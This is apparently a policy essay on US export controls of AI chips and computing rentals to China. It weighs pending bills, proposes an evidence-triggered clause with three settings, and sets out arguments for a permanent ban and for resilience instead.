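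Rented computing is easier to take back than chips. Moolenaar would apply the same technical limit to rentals as to chip sales, and would also require checks on customers, a log of each job, and a ban on military users and frontier training runs. If returns proved steeper than expected, a provider could end the contract. That would stop future work, but the customer would keep any model it had already trained.

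### Why equipment controls pay off late

A chip ban starts to reduce China's computing power within months, because data centres can't install the chips they would have bought. New controls on chipmaking equipment take longer, because a factory that can't buy a machine this year would have needed time to install it and adjust the process before enough of its chips worked.

To illustrate the pattern with invented figures, suppose a chip ban withholds 1 million H100-equivalents a year. In this example, Chinese factories now make 1 million a year and their output grows 60% annually, but a new equipment ban cuts this growth to 20% from the third year.

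| Time since the bans began | Withheld by the chip ban | Withheld by the equipment ban |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 million | 0 |
| 4 years | 4 million | 2.4 million |
| 6 years | 6 million | 13.4 million |

Someone who expects decisive AI progress by 2028 would get almost nothing from a new equipment ban, while someone who expects it in 2032 would get more than twice as much from the equipment ban as from the chip ban. Older equipment controls are already producing benefits. Feith's testimony, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), cites the block on extreme ultraviolet machines since 2019 as the clearest success.

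Equipment controls are poorly suited to frequent adjustment, because a machine sold during a brief loosening can make chips for many years. Controls on servicing are easier to adjust. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would restrict sales of chipmaking tools and give allies 150 days to align their rules. An earlier version banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted tools in China, but after negotiations they would instead need American permission, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

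### The clause before Congress

On 3 December 2026 the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach the MATCH Act and two other export bills to the annual defence bill. Faisal reports that one of those two, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban for at least 18 months the sale to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell.

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), as introduced in April, contains such a rule. It would ban any chip with a TPP of 21,000 or more, and any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Exporters could still get a licence for the H200, but not for a slower chip launched in 2027 if its TPP were 4,800 or more. American sales would therefore dwindle as the older chips went out of production, even if no official changed the rule.

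The bill would also make BIS refuse every licence until two weeks after the Commerce Department gave Congress a national AI strategy. The bill sets no deadline for the strategy, so Commerce could prolong the ban by not finishing the document. BIS couldn't change the technical limits until 24 months after Congress received the strategy, and it would need a majority vote of an interagency committee and have to give Congress 30 days' notice. Any change would have to do no harm to national security, so officials couldn't accept a small risk in return for a large commercial gain.

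Under the bill, the strategy would have to assess whether China would cut back its own chipmaking if it could buy American chips. This provision would be useful in any adjustable control. Believers and doubters disagree about this question, but the bill doesn't make any limit depend on the answer.

### A model clause

A clause that did respond to evidence might read as follows. The numbers are starting points for negotiation.

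1. BIS keeps computing exports to China in one of three settings.
   - *Closed*: BIS refuses licences for advanced chips and large-scale rentals.
   - *Rent*: Chinese companies may rent computing power equal to 5% of what American buyers acquired in the previous year. Providers can end the contracts with 30 days' notice.
   - *Sell*: Chinese companies may also buy chips equal to another 5%. No chip may be better than the best one that China makes at a rate of 200,000 a year.
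2. The clause starts in Closed. Every 1 March and 1 September, a board certifies a returns index, Chinese chip output, matching costs and the model lag.
3. BIS moves one setting looser if, at two reviews in a row, the returns index is 50 or less or Chinese output is at least 50% of American purchases.
4. BIS moves one setting tighter if, at any review, the returns index is 70 or more and Chinese output is 35% or less.
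5. BIS delays a loosening by six months if a new dangerous capability has appeared that would take more than 30 million H100-hours to match.
6. If the board misses a review, the setting stays the same. Licence requirements for countries other than China expire every two years unless BIS publishes evidence that buyers there are diverting chips.
7. Allies and exporters get 90 days' notice of a loosening. Allies get 14 days' confidential notice of a tightening.
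8. The president may depart from the clause for 120 days after giving Congress written reasons. A longer departure needs a new law.
9. Controls on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory stay outside the clause.

The *returns index* measures how much additional compute improves models when methods stay the same. A laboratory trains a series of models with identical methods but different amounts of compute, then measures how much each tenfold increase in compute lengthens the tasks the models can complete. The gain at the first review is set to 100. Task length has no upper limit, so the index wouldn't fall just because models were close to a maximum score.

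*Chinese output* is the computing power of the AI chips that China makes in a year, as a share of what American buyers acquire. In 2026 it was probably between 1% and 8%. Feith cites a figure of 1–2% from the Institute for Progress, while Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei and Nvidia imply 4–8%. The board would use the median of at least five estimates.

The *matching compute* is the amount used by the smallest training run known to reach a particular capability, such as finding serious flaws in most software. Using this measure revives the floor-and-ceiling test from the 1990s, because chip controls can protect only capabilities that still take a lot of compute. The 30-million-hour threshold is about ten times what DeepSeek used for V3. If the compute needed halves every eight months, then after about 27 months a capability at that threshold would take only as much compute as V3 did.

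The *model lag*, about six and a half months in autumn 2026, shouldn't affect the setting. If the lag shrinks, a believer will conclude that China has become more dangerous, while a doubter will conclude that the controls don't work. The cause of the change matters more than the change itself. If the lag shrinks while Chinese output stays low, the likely causes are copying, smuggling or better methods, and the remedy might be better security at American AI companies. The board would publish the lag with an explanation.

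The board would have three members: the head of an Energy Department laboratory, an intelligence official, and an outside statistician chosen by Congress. BIS wouldn't have a vote, because it applies the rule and belongs to a department that also promotes exports.

The gap between 50 and 70 keeps the setting from changing too often. Suppose the true index is 60 and readings have a standard error of 8 points. With a single threshold at 60, about half the readings would fall on each side, so the rule could change at almost any review. With the gap, the chance of a mistaken loosening is about 1%, because it takes two readings in a row at 50 or below. A mistaken tightening is more likely, at about 11% per review, because it takes only one reading at 70 or above. The clause allows this imbalance because China keeps any chips it has bought.

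### Two futures

In the steep future below, returns to compute seem to fade in late 2027 and then recover, much as OpenAI's pretraining seems to have stalled for two years before it sped up. In the flat future, returns keep falling and Chinese factories expand quickly. Chinese output is given as a percentage of American purchases.

| Review | Steep: returns index | Steep: Chinese output | Steep: setting | Flat: returns index | Flat: Chinese output | Flat: setting |
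|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | 100 | 4 | Closed | 100 | 6 | Closed |
| September 2027 | 48 | 4 | Closed | 65 | 12 | Closed |
| March 2028 | 46 | 5 | Rent | 49 | 20 | Closed |
| September 2028 | 60 | 5 | Rent | 45 | 32 | Rent |
| March 2029 | 85 | 6 | Closed | 40 | 45 | Sell |
| September 2029 | 90 | 6 | Closed | 35 | 60 | Sell |

In the steep future, the clause wrongly allows Chinese companies to rent computing power from June 2028, after the 90 days' notice, until April 2029, when the 30-day contracts run out. At 2026 volumes, 5% of American purchases is about 860,000 H100-equivalents, slightly less than Chinese companies were already renting in autumn 2026. Renting that much would raise China's total from about 3.6 million to 4.5 million and shorten the lag by about two months. China would still have the models trained on the rented computing power after the contracts ended.

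In the flat future, the clause acts slowly. The index first falls below 50 in March 2028, but American companies can't sell chips until June 2029. By then Chinese factories make about half as much computing power as American buyers acquire, and many customers have settled on Huawei.

Acting on a single low reading would let those sales begin six months earlier. But in the steep future, it would also let Chinese companies buy chips from June 2028 to March 2029, and they would keep those chips after sales stopped. So doubters can get a faster clause only if believers accept more irreversible mistakes.

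If returns stay steep while Chinese output rises, the setting remains Closed until that output reaches half of American purchases. If returns flatten while Chinese chipmaking stays slow, the clause opens on the same schedule, and American companies should win back more customers.

### Why the trigger has to work both ways

A trigger that could only loosen the control would have left the setting at Rent after the false alarm in the steep future. With a true index of 60 and the same measurement error, the chance of two mistaken low readings in a row at some point in ten years is about 18%. Because a one-way trigger would make the first such mistake permanent, believers would have good reason to reject it even if they thought the thresholds were fair.

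A rule that can only loosen controls makes more sense when it is based on foreign availability, because a country that has learned to make a chip seldom loses the ability. Returns to compute can recover after a slump, so a rule based on them needs to allow the controls to be tightened again.

Even a two-way trigger can't undo past sales, which is why the model clause allows rentals first.

### Objections to the clause

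AI companies hold much of the evidence on returns, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both kept important parts of theirs private. These companies have an interest in the result, because evidence of steep returns would help keep chips from their Chinese competitors. Nvidia has the opposite interest. The board could avoid relying on either side by having a government laboratory train a series of models. These would be much smaller than the leading models, so the tests might not detect gains that appear only at large scale. It would be useful for the board to check the laboratory's findings against companies' own results, obtained confidentially, and it could publish a range without revealing anybody's methods.

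Chinese output is hard to measure too. SemiAnalysis put Huawei's 2025 output at about 800,000 AI chips, four times the Trump administration's estimate. In December 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) cited a forecast that output of Huawei's 910C chip would reach "a few million" in 2026. Epoch AI later gave a lower estimate for all of Huawei's AI chips.

Moolenaar wanted a yearly estimate from the intelligence agencies. Phillips-Robins and Tan object that these agencies aren't set up for this kind of commercial work, and that one bad estimate could allow or block a year's worth of orders. Two reviews a year and a median of several estimates would reduce both problems. A stricter rule that required every estimate to pass the threshold would hardly ever loosen the control. When the highest estimate is eight times the lowest, the lowest reaches 50% only once the highest reaches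 400%.

Beijing might try to manipulate the indicators, for example by exaggerating Huawei's output to get the controls loosened. Trade records, dismantled chips and satellite pictures of data centres would make that difficult. Chinese developers could hide their best models more easily, which is another reason not to adjust the setting in response to the model lag.

A control with a known end date also gives the other side a reason to wait. Chinese buyers could respond to an 18-month ban by postponing their orders. But if effective compute grows fourfold a year, the frontier will have eight times as much by the time the ban ends, so buyers would lose little by waiting only if growth had slowed. The model clause has review dates but no end date, and Beijing can't get the control loosened just by waiting. The prospect of renewed sales could even help Washington, because Chinese companies that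 expect to buy from Nvidia again have less reason to rebuild their software around Huawei's chips.

Companies complain with more reason that changing rules make it hard to plan. ITIF points out that the Trump administration restricted chip-design software in May 2025 and lifted the restriction in July, while also reversing itself on the H20. Under the model clause, a company would know the thresholds and review dates, and each review could move the rule by at most one setting. That would still leave too much uncertainty for a company building a factory, which is one reason to leave equipment controls out of the clause. A cloud provider could tolerate it more easily because it could charge more for a contract it might have to end.

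Expiry dates should apply only to the parts of the policy that have large downsides and add little protection. Licence requirements for countries such as Brazil are a good candidate, because they annoy governments that aren't the target. If Washington let them lapse by accident, some chips might leak to China, but BIS could restore the requirement for any country where it found diversion. An accidental lapse of the main ban could let hundreds of thousands of chips into China within months.

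#### When officials ignore the rule

The hardest problem is that officials may not follow the clause. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) accuse Washington of knowingly protecting loopholes that China can exploit. A president who wants a trade deal could dismiss an inconvenient reading, and one who wants to look tough could ignore evidence that a control had stopped working.

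The Overwatch Act would give Congress 30 days to examine each licence. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, compares this with the process that Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. But under the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), Congress would have to enact a joint resolution to block a licence, and the president could veto it. Presidents vetoed the arms-sale resolutions that Congress passed, and by 2025 no such resolution had stopped a sale.

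Under the model clause, the president needs the votes instead, because a departure ends after 120 days unless Congress passes a law to extend it. Congress would also have to stop officials from making the same change under emergency powers, which they relied on for years after the old export law expired. Even then, a lot of chips could be shipped in 120 days. It would be safer to let the president tighten the rule immediately but require Congress to approve any unscheduled loosening before it takes effect.

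A rule that BIS can rewrite in a day gives little assurance, so allies may hesitate to give up sales for it, and Chinese companies can't rely on continued access to the chips it allows. A limit fixed in law gives more assurance, but it can remain in force many years after it stops being useful, as the satellite rules did. The model clause fixes how the government will respond to evidence and lets the limit itself change. This works only if people trust the board more than the officials it constrains.

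### The case for a firm, lasting ban

Supporters of a permanent ban can argue that a government with a large advantage in compute should protect it, and that an adjustable rule sets up a procedure for giving it away. On Feith's account, compute is probably the decisive factor in the AI contest, and China is far behind in both the quality and the number of its chips. Leaders of Chinese AI companies themselves say that a shortage of chips holds them back.

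Flexibility also creates openings for evasion. Feith believes that dropping the AI Diffusion Rule without a formal replacement let Chinese companies' subsidiaries in Malaysia, Singapore and elsewhere buy servers full of Blackwell chips until BIS clarified the rules a year later. He also cites an estimate that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's computing power. If officials struggle to enforce a simple ban, they may find it harder to enforce a control with three settings, a quota and 30-day contracts.

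Every review would attract lobbying too. Senator Jim Banks told Nvidia's chief executive in December 2026 that the company had spent $5 million fighting an earlier export bill. Beijing would have a reason to make its threats in the weeks before each decision. Neither Nvidia nor Beijing would gain much from such pressure if everyone believed the ban was permanent.

Feith has a good reply to the worry that a ban creates Chinese competitors. China came to dominate solar panels, batteries, electric vehicles, shipbuilding and high-speed rail without comparable American controls. Chip sales could also help Chinese cloud companies compete with American ones, so Nvidia's share of the Chinese market is a poor measure of American success.

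These arguments are strongest for the next few years. If AI starts to replace the best human researchers in 2027, a ban has to hold only briefly, and mistakenly loosening controls even for a short time could be very harmful. In the invented payoff table, the ban is the best choice if the chance of steep returns is above about two-thirds.

These arguments give weaker support for a *lasting* ban. China's success in solar panels shows that it can build an industry without being provoked, but it doesn't show that provocation makes no difference. Nobody can promise that a ban will be permanent, as the reversal on the H20 showed. A ban without agreed conditions for ending it may end when a president wants something from Beijing.

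### The case for resilience instead

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan take the opposite view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They argue that governments should stop relying on scarce chips and prepare for a world in which dangerous AI is widely available. They use *resilience* to mean society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

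They argue that trying to stop the spread of AI is brittle. Nuclear controls were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. But the main techniques for building AI are well known, and anyone can download models that are at most a few months behind the best. If a government relies mainly on scarcity, one discovery that makes training much cheaper could undo its policy and leave it with few other defences ready.

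Restrictions also tend to grow. A government trying to keep dangerous abilities from spreading would eventually have to control downloadable models and online access to closed ones, and perhaps license each new release. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of such measures to say where they would stop.

Resilience worked when the internet made new kinds of attack possible. Companies paid people to report flaws, improved their browsers and operating systems, and installed fixes faster, while governments left computers unrestricted. Free tools that find software flaws far faster than people can have been available for years, and they have helped defenders more than attackers. For AI, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend helping hospitals, schools and power grids to find their own weaknesses, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. These measures help whether an attacker uses a Chinese model, an American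 one or no AI at all.

Advocates of dropping chip controls can make several further arguments. Chatham House argues that developers will get around any single point of control. Cremean (2026), in a law-review article, argues that export controls on AI have marginal benefits at best and can be counterproductive. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes how China is focusing on using cheap, nearly-leading models in factories and devices, where a shortage of the best chips matters less. Dropping the controls would also remove one of Beijing's reasons to restrict minerals and give Chinese companies a larger stake in peace over Taiwan. Spending on resilience would help in all four futures, which no chip policy would do.

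But these sources don't all support dropping the controls. Kapoor and Narayanan call chip controls a "modest intervention" on which reasonable people can disagree. Rhodium Group finds that the controls still hold China's computing power well below America's. Chatham House wants layered controls, including limits on large training runs and checks on who uses the best models through the cloud.

Resilience also addresses only part of the argument for controls. Patching a hospital network makes it safer from criminals with a downloaded model, but does nothing about a rival that can use American chips to run ten times as many AI researchers or weapons designers as it otherwise could. Someone who cares mainly about misuse could therefore reasonably give up the controls in return for a large resilience programme, but someone who cares about the military balance could not.

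Chip controls and resilience compete more for political attention than for money. Kapoor and Narayanan think governments neglect resilience because it needs many agencies and legislatures to cooperate, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. Ending chip controls wouldn't remove that obstacle. Keeping them could make resilience more useful, since a delay of a few months helps much more if defenders use it to fix their systems.
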